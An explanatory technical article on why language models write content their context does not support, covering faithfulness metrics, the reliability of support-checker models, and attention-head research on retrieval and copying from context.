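# How language models come to write what their context does not support, and how to train them to prefer supported outputs

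## What an unfaithful output is and how a model uses its context

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time by predicting which piece is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on numerical weights, which developers set by training the model on a very large body of writing. The weights store much of the knowledge in that writing. In many everyday uses, the model also receives material to work from, called its context. For example, a user may paste in a report and ask for a summary. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search tool fetches pages and the model uses them to answer a question. Models often write things that their context does not support. The popular word for this, "hallucination", is too broad to be much help, because people also apply it to false statements that a model makes without any context.

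### Faithful and factual

An output is faithful if the context supports every statement in it, whether or not the context is true. It is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the context mentions it. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to be faithful, illustrates the difference with a one-row patient record: age 45, male, persistent cough, pneumonia, treatment "Antibiotics". The output "45 y.o. male with a cough due to pneumonia is given antibiotics" is both faithful and factual, while one about a 21-year-old woman with a migraine is neither. Replacing "antibiotics" with "amoxicillin" in the first output makes it unfaithful, because the record does not name the drug. The paper still classes it as factual, because doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia.

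The word "factual" is slightly too strong here. Although amoxicillin is a good guess about patients with pneumonia in general, nothing in the record establishes what this patient took. A nurse who reads the note cannot tell that the drug's name came from the model's stored knowledge and everything else from the record. An output can also be faithful but false, for example if it repeats a diagnosis of pneumonia that the record lists by mistake.

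Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, would relax this standard for summaries. They argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is true, much as a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Their own data show that this is risky, since over 90% of the material that models of the time added when summarizing news articles was wrong. However, a survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, cites work in which more than half of the unsupported names and other entities in summaries were correct. At either rate, someone has to check each addition against facts outside the context, whereas anyone with the context can check faithfulness.

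### Contradicting the context and adding to it

Li and colleagues call an output unfaithful if it contains any stretch of text that the input does not support, and they sort such stretches by their relation to the input. Their example is a short news text in which the US drug regulator approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014, while a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year. A summary contradicts this text if it states that the regulator "rejected" the Ebola vaccine, puts the approval in 2014, or describes the Ebola vaccine as unlikely to be ready. The last two errors use only words and dates from the source but join them wrongly. A summary stating that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine instead adds to the context, as "amoxicillin" does. The statement is true, but the text neither supports it nor rules it out.

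Papers usually call contradictions intrinsic errors and additions extrinsic errors. The terms come from Maynez and colleagues, who defined intrinsic errors slightly differently, as those that misuse material from the source. For example, one of their models wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" about an article in which Khan was only the likely Labour candidate. This error is intrinsic by their definition, but it is an addition by the stricter test of contradiction, because nothing in the article rules out that he had been mayor. Counts of the two error types from different papers are therefore not exactly comparable.

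In that 2020 study, annotators read single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found one or both types of error in more than 70% of them, and additions in most. Current models do much better, at least on easier tasks. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) covers systems that turn small sets of linked facts into sentences. Two judge models found a faithfulness failure in 2% to 10% of outputs from prompted general-purpose models, and in 12% to 23% of outputs from two smaller models that the researchers trained on the task.

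### From context to output, token by token

Write $x$ for the question or instruction, $c$ for the context and $y$ for the output. The model defines a probability $p(y \mid x, c)$ for every possible output. It builds that probability up from tokens, which are words or fragments of words:

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far, and $T$ is the length of the output. Each token's probability depends on $y_{<t}$ as well as on the context $c$. It also depends on the model's weights, which the notation omits and which produce a fluent answer even when $c$ is empty. An early error affects the rest of the output, because once the model has written "amoxicillin", the word is part of $y_{<t}$ and the model predicts all later tokens as a continuation of it.

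At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

The logits come out of a stack of layers. Each position in the text has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, gives the update that a layer $\ell$ makes to the stream $h$, leaving out a rescaling step:

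$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}), \qquad h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

The stream is thus a running sum. Every component reads the current total and adds to it, and the model computes the logits from the final total at the last position.

$\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for the layer's attention heads. Each head gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The patient's record can influence the next word only through these heads. $\mathrm{MLP}$ is the feed-forward layer. It works on the current position alone (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025), so anything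 it adds that isn't already in the stream must come from its learned weights. Researchers think much of a model's knowledge is stored in the feed-forward layers.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how copying from the context and stored knowledge can compete. The model has written "is given", and the next token is either "antibiotics" or "amoxicillin", both with a logit of 1 from the rest of the network. One head copies from the record by attending to the word "Antibiotics" and adding 3 to that word's logit. A feed-forward layer, working on a stream that already carries "pneumonia" and "treatment", adds stored knowledge by raising the logit of "amoxicillin" by 2. The totals are 4 and 3, which give probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the model samples tokens in proportion to their probability, it writes "amoxicillin", the unfaithful word, about one time in four. If the head is masked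 by setting its attention weights to zero, the totals become 1 and 3, and the probability of "amoxicillin" rises to 88%. Real models spread this work over many heads and layers, but their contributions add in the same way.

Training changes the weights and so changes the size of these contributions. Supervised fine-tuning uses example inputs paired with answers, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives every token of each answer a higher probability. If an answer contains an unsupported detail, that detail becomes more probable too.

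Preference training takes a better and a worse output for the same input and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. For faithfulness, the worse output contains unsupported content. Developers either collect such outputs from a model or produce them on purpose.

### Scoring faithfulness

The common procedure is to split an output into short statements and use a second model, the support checker, to judge whether the context supports each one. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for testing retrieval systems, does this with two prompts. The first instructs a language model to write one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. The second contains the context and the list of statements, with instructions to give a brief explanation and a yes or no for each. The score is the fraction of statements that are supported.

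The amoxicillin sentence can reasonably be split into four statements: the patient is a 45-year-old male, he has a cough, the cough is due to pneumonia, and he receives amoxicillin. The record supports the first three, so the score is 0.75. The output is still unfaithful by the definition above, since one unsupported statement is enough. Some evaluations therefore report the share of outputs with no unsupported statements.

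The score of 0.75 depends on how the output is split into statements and how strictly they are checked. If the splitter separates age from sex, the same output has five statements and scores 0.80. The third statement is also an inference, because the record lists a cough and a diagnosis but never links them. A strict checker could reject it, which would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.50. An output that consisted only of "The patient is a 45-year-old male" would get a perfect 1.0. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) points out that all such scores have this weakness, because an output with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Evaluators need a separate measure of how much of the relevant content an output covers.

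ROUGE, an older score that is standard for summaries, counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. It does not use the context. If the reference is the faithful twelve-word sentence ending in "antibiotics", the amoxicillin version shares eleven of its words and scores 0.92 on single-word overlap. "A man aged 45 with pneumonia and a persistent cough received antibiotics" is also faithful and twelve words long, but it scores 0.50.

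Overlap can therefore fall while faithfulness rises, especially when the references themselves contain unsupported material. The BBC summaries in XSum, the dataset that Maynez and colleagues studied, are introductory sentences written by journalists, and they often include true facts that the rest of the article lacks. A model that stops adding such facts shares fewer words with the references. When Duong and colleagues applied their preference training to Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, its XSum score on AlignScore, an automatic measure of support by the source, rose from 56.25 for ordinary fine-tuning to 65.10, while ROUGE-L fell from 34.92 to 27.58. On summaries of medical papers, AlignScore rose even more, from 46.89 to 58.17, and ROUGE-L barely moved (24.58 to 24.00). This contrast is consistent with XSum's references causing the drop in overlap, but does not prove it. A fall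 in overlap is not in itself evidence of faithfulness, since overlap also collapsed in the same experiments when badly chosen training samples made the model repeat itself.

### How far to trust a support checker

This method depends on the checker's accuracy. Es and colleagues found that their scores matched human annotators' choice of answer in 95% of comparisons, but the test was easy because one answer came from a model with the context and the other from a model without it. Later tests were harder. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran a range of checkers on four collections of human-labelled summaries. None averaged as much as 78% balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of faithful outputs accepted and the share of unfaithful outputs caught. Random guessing would score 50%. Open models from 2026 do better.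 Liu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, of about 86 and 88 for two of them on a cleaned-up test set.

Checkers are least able to catch the amoxicillin type of error. Tamber and colleagues improved their checker by showing it human annotations of other summaries of the same article, which brought balanced accuracy to 84% on the hardest collection. Annotators had marked 84 summaries there as "benign", meaning the added content was true but absent from the article, and the improved checker still passed 50 of them as consistent. Checkers built on textual entailment, which estimate whether one text follows from another, have the same weakness. In a comparison with 51 human-annotated summaries of clinical trials, *Faithful by Design* (2026) found that entailment scores tracked unsupported claims more weakly than any other quality the annotators rated. An invented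 mechanism of action can score well because nothing in the trial record contradicts it.

One likely reason is that a checker has stored knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judge models to grade answers strictly against a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. The newer GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. These judges compared answers with a short reference rather than a document, so the result applies to support checking only by analogy, but it is a good reason to use a recent model as the checker.

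Checkers also differ in strictness, and these differences are larger than most of the differences between models. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave identical outputs from research assistants to five checkers. The share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. The same checkers behaved as follows on 208 scientific claims with human labels.

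| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| Ragas | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The most lenient checker misses almost half of the unsupported claims, and the strictest throws out three quarters of the good ones. Most of the rise from 3% to 18%, Goo and colleagues conclude, consists of supported citations that strict checkers wrongly reject. The arithmetic is worth writing down. If a share $u$ of statements is truly unsupported, and a checker accepts a share $r$ of supported statements and rejects a share $s$ of unsupported ones, it flags

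$$m = u\,s + (1-u)(1-r).$$

With $r = 0.25$ it would flag at least 75% of any set of statements, yet no checker flagged more than about 18% of the assistants' citations. The acceptance rates in the table therefore cannot hold for those citations, and an error rate measured on one kind of text does not carry over to another. The formula also shows that, for fixed $r$ and $s$, a larger share of flags are false alarms as models improve. If 2% of statements are unsupported, a good checker with $r = 0.95$ and $s = 0.90$ flags 6.7% of statements, and nearly three quarters of those flags are false alarms. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern. Its two judges agreed fairly well on the outputs of the weaker, fine-tuned systems, but each raised spurious flags of its own on the better ones.

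Some of the disagreement has no right answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 items from 14 test sets for checkers and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Incomplete or indirect documents caused the largest share of the ambiguity, followed by vague wording, steps that need outside knowledge, and rounding of numbers. The cough "due to" pneumonia is similarly ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items moved MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, from second place to fifth. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that a judge model marked down inferences that human readers accepted and gave top marks to outputs that stayed close to the source's wording and conveyed little.

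Splitting can also cause errors. From the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", a splitter may extract only the claim that France has 64.5 million people. A checker may then reject that claim because its source counts the overseas departments. Liu and colleagues keep such qualifiers attached to the claim. But on short claims with the evidence supplied, checking the whole claim at once still beat every splitting method they tried, by 0.3 points of F1 with one model and about 4 with another. Splitting is worthwhile on long outputs, where a single verdict gives little indication of which sentence is wrong.

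Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six models as fact-checkers on claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Accuracy dropped when the relevant passage was in a longer source or spread across several sources, and all six models were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary ones. The size of the checker also matters. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a human annotator labelled 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of them depending on the test set, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. If a training method raises a faithfulness score by two or three points under a checker of that quality, the model may have become more faithful, or its outputs may only have moved towards what the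 checker accepts.

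## The attention heads that copy from the context, and what happens when they fail

In the toy calculation above, a single head copied "Antibiotics" from the patient's record, and masking it made the unfaithful word much more likely. Researchers have found heads in real models that copy in this way. When researchers mask enough of these heads, the model still writes fluent text, but much of it has no support in the context. It is harder to establish whether unfaithful outputs from an unmasked model also arise because these heads fail to copy.

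### Induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). When a token appears again, the head raises the probability of the token that followed it earlier. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. The induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to that position and raises the logit of the token there, "sat".

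To identify these heads, Olsson and colleagues gave a model a random sequence of tokens twice. Stored knowledge doesn't help predict the second copy, so a head that makes the correct tokens more likely must be using the first. In small models made only of attention layers, they found strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement in prediction as the context grows. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

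Exact matching would not be enough for the patient's record, because the model has just written "is given", which the record does not contain. If it had written "treatment", the same word in the record would lead to "Antibiotics". Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in larger models also match tokens that are only similar, and showed examples from translation, where A and its match are the same word in two languages. They could not prove that induction heads do this in general.

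### How to detect a retrieval head

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from anywhere in a long text, without assuming how a head finds its target. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend time in San Francisco. They checked by hand that the model could not answer from stored knowledge, so a correct answer had to come from the context. They ran about 600 tests per model, combining three question-and-needle pairs, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle depths.

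While the model writes its answer, the procedure examines every head at every step. A head counts as having copied the current token $w$ if two conditions hold:

1. $w$ is one of the tokens in the needle.
2. The position that receives the most attention from the head lies inside the needle and contains $w$.

Write $k$ for the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ for the set of tokens that head $h$ copied in this sense. The head's retrieval score is

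$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

If the needle has ten tokens and the head copies nine of them, the score is 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over all the tests and classed a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

The score counts a word only if the model copies it exactly from the context. If a record contains "male" and the model writes "man", no head's score increases for that word, even though the output is faithful. The score also depends only on where a head attends, not on what the head then adds to the residual stream.

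Only about 3% to 6% of heads passed the threshold, and between 45% and 73% never copied anything. The tests covered models from four families with 6 to 34 billion parameters, plus one larger mixture-of-experts model. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every context tried, while weaker heads copied only certain parts, such as the sandwich or the park.

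Further training barely changes which heads these are. A base model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of models trained further from it, including chat models and models trained for longer texts. Scores from different model families correlated below 0.1, but this means little because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

*HeadMem* (2026) connects retrieval heads to induction. It detected retrieval heads with its own score, then tested them on random sequences shown twice. In a Llama model, these heads had an average induction score of 0.195, against 0.023 for the other heads. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the detection and induction scores was 0.70 for Llama and 0.45 for Mistral. In Qwen2.5, the detected heads attended to the matching word itself instead of the token after it. In all three models, the heads matched words from the question to the same words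 in the context and missed evidence that shared no token with the question.

### What masking does to retrieval

Wu and colleagues then masked the top retrieval heads and repeated the test with new needles. With about 50 heads masked, roughly 5% of the total, every model scored below 50% on retrieval. Masking the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect. They saw three types of error:

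- In incomplete retrieval, the answer contains part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park.
- In hallucination, the model makes up an answer, for example recommending a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.
- In wrong extraction, the model copies an irrelevant passage from the surrounding text.

Incomplete answers appeared first, once the heads with scores above 0.4 had been masked, and hallucinations became more common as more heads were masked. One would expect this if several heads each copy part of the needle and the remaining heads partly make up for the masked ones.

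The effect was smaller on a more realistic task. Wu and colleagues generated questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have seen in training. Masking retrieval heads in a Mistral model lowered its F1 score on these questions by between 9.2% and 23.1%. Masking also reduced performance when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, since each step refers back to the question. It made little difference when the model answered general-knowledge questions directly.

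Wu and colleagues also looked at cases where the model failed with no heads disabled. When it extracted the wrong passage, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place. When it hallucinated, they mostly attended to the first token of the input. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to copy must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token.

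*INTRYGUE* (2026) found a weaker version of this pattern in retrieval-augmented generation. It measured how much attention the five strongest induction heads gave to the first token, and compared hallucinated responses with grounded ones. In a random pair with one response of each kind, the hallucinated one has the higher figure 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The pattern is therefore linked to natural errors, but many unfaithful responses don't show it.

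### The pilot study behind RHIO

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, extended the masking experiment from short answers to paragraphs. They had a practical reason: their method, RHIO, trains a model on unfaithful samples that come from masking its own heads. (DeCoRe, a decoding method, also uses a masked model, and subtracts its predictions from the normal ones.)

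The pilot study used Llama-2 chat models and questions from CLAPNQ, a dataset of real search queries. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage that answers it and four other retrieved documents. Huang and colleagues masked from 0 to 100 of the top retrieval heads and used MiniCheck to measure faithfulness, averaging the support for each sentence in a response. Faithfulness fell as they masked more heads. The scores with 0 and 100 heads masked, along with a control in which they masked random other heads, were as follows.

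| Model size | No masking | 100 random other heads masked | 100 retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 80.1 | 77.1 | 35.9 |
| 13B | 80.1 | 75.1 | 41.1 |
| 70B | 86.4 | 88.2 | 51.5 |

Huang and colleagues also compared the model's errors with and without masking. Using 50 unfaithful responses from the 7B model, they sorted errors by hand into fabricated (entirely made up), incomplete (partly supported, with the rest made up) and inconsistent (contradicting the documents). Incomplete errors were the most common in both cases, followed by fabricated ones. They took this similarity as a sign that retrieval heads may explain faithfulness in long answers.

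I would not put much weight on that step.

The table shows that faithful answers depend on these heads, but similar error frequencies do not show a shared cause. The three categories describe the finished text, and almost any fault that lets a model use its documents only partially would produce mostly half-supported answers. A useful control would have been to damage the model's use of the documents another way, such as by deleting half of each one, and count the errors again. The sample of 50 responses is also small, so a category with a true share of 50% could easily come out anywhere from 36% to 64%.

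Masking 100 heads may also have disabled some that aren't retrieval heads. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, and if 3% to 6% of them are retrieval heads, only 31 to 61 would pass the threshold of Wu and colleagues. At least 39 of the masked heads would then fail it, and some of those may do quite different work. The 13B model has 1,600 heads, so 48 to 96 would pass. The 70B model is a better test because 3% of its 5,120 heads is 154, so all 100 masked heads would probably pass. Its score still fell by 35 points, compared with 44 for the 7B model, so excessive masking can't fully explain the drops.

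Random heads are also a fairly weak control. Juli Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, recommends comparing the chosen heads with others from the same layers and measuring the effect on an unrelated task. She removed heads one at a time from GPT-2 small, an old model with 144 heads. Removing one of the five heads most important for a copying task lowered the log-probability of the correct token by an average of 0.412 on new examples, compared with 0.051 for heads from the same layers. But removing the five heads also affected arithmetic. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, a difference that random sets of heads matched or exceeded about 8% of the time. The difference shrank to 0.056 in a larger run, so heads can matter a great deal for copying without being specific to it.

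Juli Huang also points out that setting a head's contribution to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state. Researchers also commonly make the programming error of zeroing part of a layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. Correcting this error gave an entirely different top five heads. RHIO avoids the error because it defines masking as setting the attention weights to zero, which happens before the mixing.

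There is direct evidence that masking retrieval heads damages more than faithfulness. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes masked models that lose track of names, formatting instructions and their own reasoning. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) masked 25 heads of a related type and got similar failures. In one example, the model correctly calculated −9 but failed to find it among the multiple-choice options and concluded that it was missing. Some outputs were ungrammatical. A support checker is likely to reject garbled sentences as well as fluent inventions, so part of the fall from 80 to 36 may come from general damage. Huang and colleagues themselves suspect that masking 150 heads makes the text less coherent.

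### Heads that change from token to token

The retrieval score is an average over many tests, and it produces one fixed list of heads per model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two conditions separately at each token, using random strings as needles so that the models could not have seen them in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but the set kept changing, and 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once.

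They then ran each step twice, once to find which heads were copying and once with those heads masked. This did far more harm than masking the same number of heads from the top of the fixed list. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20, even though some heads from the fixed list became active in their place. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the procedure selects exactly the heads that are copying the right token at that moment, while a fixed list always includes some idle heads.

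A fixed list of heads as long as the one in the RHIO pilot probably covers nearly all of the copying, at least on this task, though a short list misses a good deal of it. Lin and colleagues claim that even a long list leaves out most of the active heads. They cite the Jaccard similarity between the active heads and the fixed list (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either), which fell from 0.35 for a list of 20 to 0.12 for a list of 100. But with 13 active heads and a list of 100, the similarity cannot exceed 0.13 even if the list contains all 13. The exact figure of 0.1236 means that the top 100 included about 12 of the active heads, whereas the top 20 included only 8 or 9.

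### Heads that carry meaning without copying words

Both methods detect only literal copying, but a faithful answer often uses different words from its source. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) therefore measures what a head adds to the output. In the paper's example, the correct answer is "Yuki", and the relevant part of the context mentions the Eiffel Tower. A head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and still raise the logit of "Yuki", but the retrieval score gives it no credit because the two tokens differ.

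Their method, LOCOS, calculates how much head $h$ adds to the logit of the correct token $y$ by attending to position $j$:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the information that the head takes from position $j$, $W_O$ converts this information into an addition to the residual stream, and $u_y$ converts that addition into a change in the logit of $y$. So $\phi_j$ is the same kind of quantity as the 3 that the copying head added in the toy calculation. In another example, a head with a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while a head with a weight of only 0.08 adds 1.3. LOCOS sums $\phi_j$ over the relevant passage and subtracts the average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text.

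Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on questions that share little wording with the passage that answers them. They disabled heads by replacing each one's query with an average query, which keeps the model closer to its normal state than zeroing does. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads cut ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling the top 50 by the older retrieval score cut it to 0.292. A ranking by a different causal test shared only two of its top ten heads with LOCOS, so Gema and colleagues treat the LOCOS heads as a group that works together rather than as individually essential.

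LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so disabling them might lower scores for that reason alone. To check, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that raise the same logit mainly from other parts of the text, and scores stayed near normal. They also tested unrelated tasks, which the RHIO pilot did not. With the LOCOS heads disabled, simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts stayed near their usual levels, so these heads seem specific to using the context.

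On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, disabling the older list of retrieval heads reduced performance more than disabling the heads LOCOS found in the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models. Answering from documents evidently takes both literal copying and the kind of transfer that LOCOS detects.

### Copying depends on earlier layers too

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tests which layers of Qwen3-8B do the copying, using short prompts that contain a famous name and require the model to repeat it. The model could use the name only within a limited window of layers. It produced the name with windows in the second half of its 36 layers, but never with windows in the first half. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end. Blocking attention to the name within either group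 also caused the most failures.

They then stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but still let the final position attend to it. Almost half the time, the model gave a different version of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". The model still identified the person but did not reproduce the exact wording. These answers resemble the amoxicillin error, because "J. R. R." is not in the prompt and must come from stored knowledge.

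In two of the five prompts, the model often gave a wrong name or no name. One prompt listed "Nobel" among ordinary objects, and the model answered "Mouse". In these prompts, the late layers had stopped attending strongly to the name. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its earlier level, nearly all the answers again referred to the right person. The copying heads can therefore fail because of a fault earlier in the computation, and masking the heads would not reveal it. These results come from one fairly small model and very short prompts, so the layer numbers may not apply to other models.

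### Errors that occur although the heads find the target

In experiments on artificial tasks, models often make errors even when their retrieval heads attend to the right part of the context, so failed retrieval does not explain every unfaithful output. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on following a path through a long list of links. Its accuracy per step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew. At most steps, retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but the total attention they gave it fell sharply. Increasing every head's attention to the tokens that the retrieval heads ranked highest improved results on some long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms, which suggests that this loss of attention is a cause of the errors.

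In other cases, the heads retrieve the right information but the model still does not use it. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a letter matches one from a few lines earlier. The most important heads attended to the right line even when the model answered incorrectly. In 27% to 43% of missed matches, these heads' outputs pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

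*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) used a simple classifier to recover the correct answer from the final layer's residual stream on trials where the model answered incorrectly. The classifier succeeded 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The correct value can therefore reach the last layer even when the model outputs a wrong one, though the classifier's success does not prove that the model could have used this information.

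## How stored knowledge overrides the context

A model can read the right part of its context and still write something else, because other parts of the model besides the copying heads also affect each token's logit. In the toy calculation from the first section, a head added 3 to the logit of "antibiotics" and a feed-forward layer added 2 to the logit of "amoxicillin". If the layer added 4 instead, the total would be 4 for "antibiotics" and 5 for "amoxicillin". The model would then write "amoxicillin" 73% of the time, even with the head still adding 3 to "antibiotics".

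Researchers have looked for this imbalance in real models by scoring how much a model draws on each source, by switching off feed-forward layers, and by searching for an internal setting that controls which source the model uses.

### Scoring the use of context and stored knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts. The responses answer questions, summarize news or turn data into text. The study covers cases where the retrieved document is accurate and relevant, so a bad document cannot explain the errors.

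The first of their two measures, the external context score, exists for every attention head. When the model writes token $t$, the procedure takes the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from head $a$. It averages their representations in the final layer and compares the average with the representation of $t$:

$$E_a(t) = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|I_a|}\sum_{j \in I_a} z_j,\; z_t\Big)$$

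Here $I_a$ is the selected set of context tokens, $z$ is the residual stream after the last layer, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The score is low if the head attends to the wrong place, or if it attends to the right place but the model writes something different.

The second measure, the parametric knowledge score, exists for every feed-forward layer. In the notation of the first section, $h'_\ell$ is the stream just before the feed-forward layer and $h_\ell$ is the stream just after it. The procedure converts both into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if the model had no further layers, and measures how far apart they are:

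$$P_\ell(t) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(h'_\ell),\, q(h_\ell)\big)$$

The function $q$ is this conversion, known as the logit lens. $\mathrm{JSD}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap. In the original toy calculation, the probability of "antibiotics" falls from 95% before the feed-forward layer to 73% after it, which gives a score of 0.05.

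The knowledge score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, but not whether the change favours the context. The divergence is symmetric, so a layer that raised "antibiotics" from 73% to 95% would also score 0.05. The context score can miss the amoxicillin error because the final-layer representations of "amoxicillin" and "antibiotics" are probably similar, so the unsupported word may score nearly as high as the supported one.

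### How the scores differ in unfaithful responses

Sun and colleagues averaged each score over all the tokens in a response. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score on faithful responses than on unfaithful ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 1,024 scores compare the context with the same representation of the written token. If faithful responses simply resemble their documents more, nearly every head will score higher on them, including heads that had no effect on the output.

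Sun and colleagues then asked whether the heads with the largest differences were copying heads, in which attending to a token tends to raise that token's logit. One can identify a copying head from its weights without running any text through the model. The weights determine a table that gives, for every pair of tokens, how much attending to one changes the logit of the other. The standard test is whether most of the table's eigenvalues are positive. The table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so finding all its eigenvalues takes a lot of computation. They instead estimated a ranking from the sum of the table's diagonal and from bounds on its eigenvalues.

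Across heads, this copying score had a correlation of 0.41 with the gap in context score between faithful and unfaithful responses, and 0.46 with how well a head's context score predicted faithfulness. Copying behaviour thus accounts for about 17% of the variation between heads in the first measure and 21% in the second.

Knowledge scores in the later feed-forward layers were higher in unfaithful responses. Sun and colleagues concluded that these layers add too much stored knowledge.

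In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed the same two scores for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on questions about company financial reports. Unfaithful responses again had lower context scores and higher knowledge scores in the later layers. However, the context scores did not correlate with copying behaviour. Tan and colleagues estimated copying with a method that takes less compute, which may have contributed to this result, but for now the evidence for the link to copying heads comes only from Llama models.

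Sun and colleagues also built a detector that adds up the knowledge scores of selected layers and subtracts the context scores of selected heads. The table gives the probability that the detector ranks a random unfaithful response from RAGTruth above a random faithful one, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | Knowledge score only | Context score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
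| Llama-2-13B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

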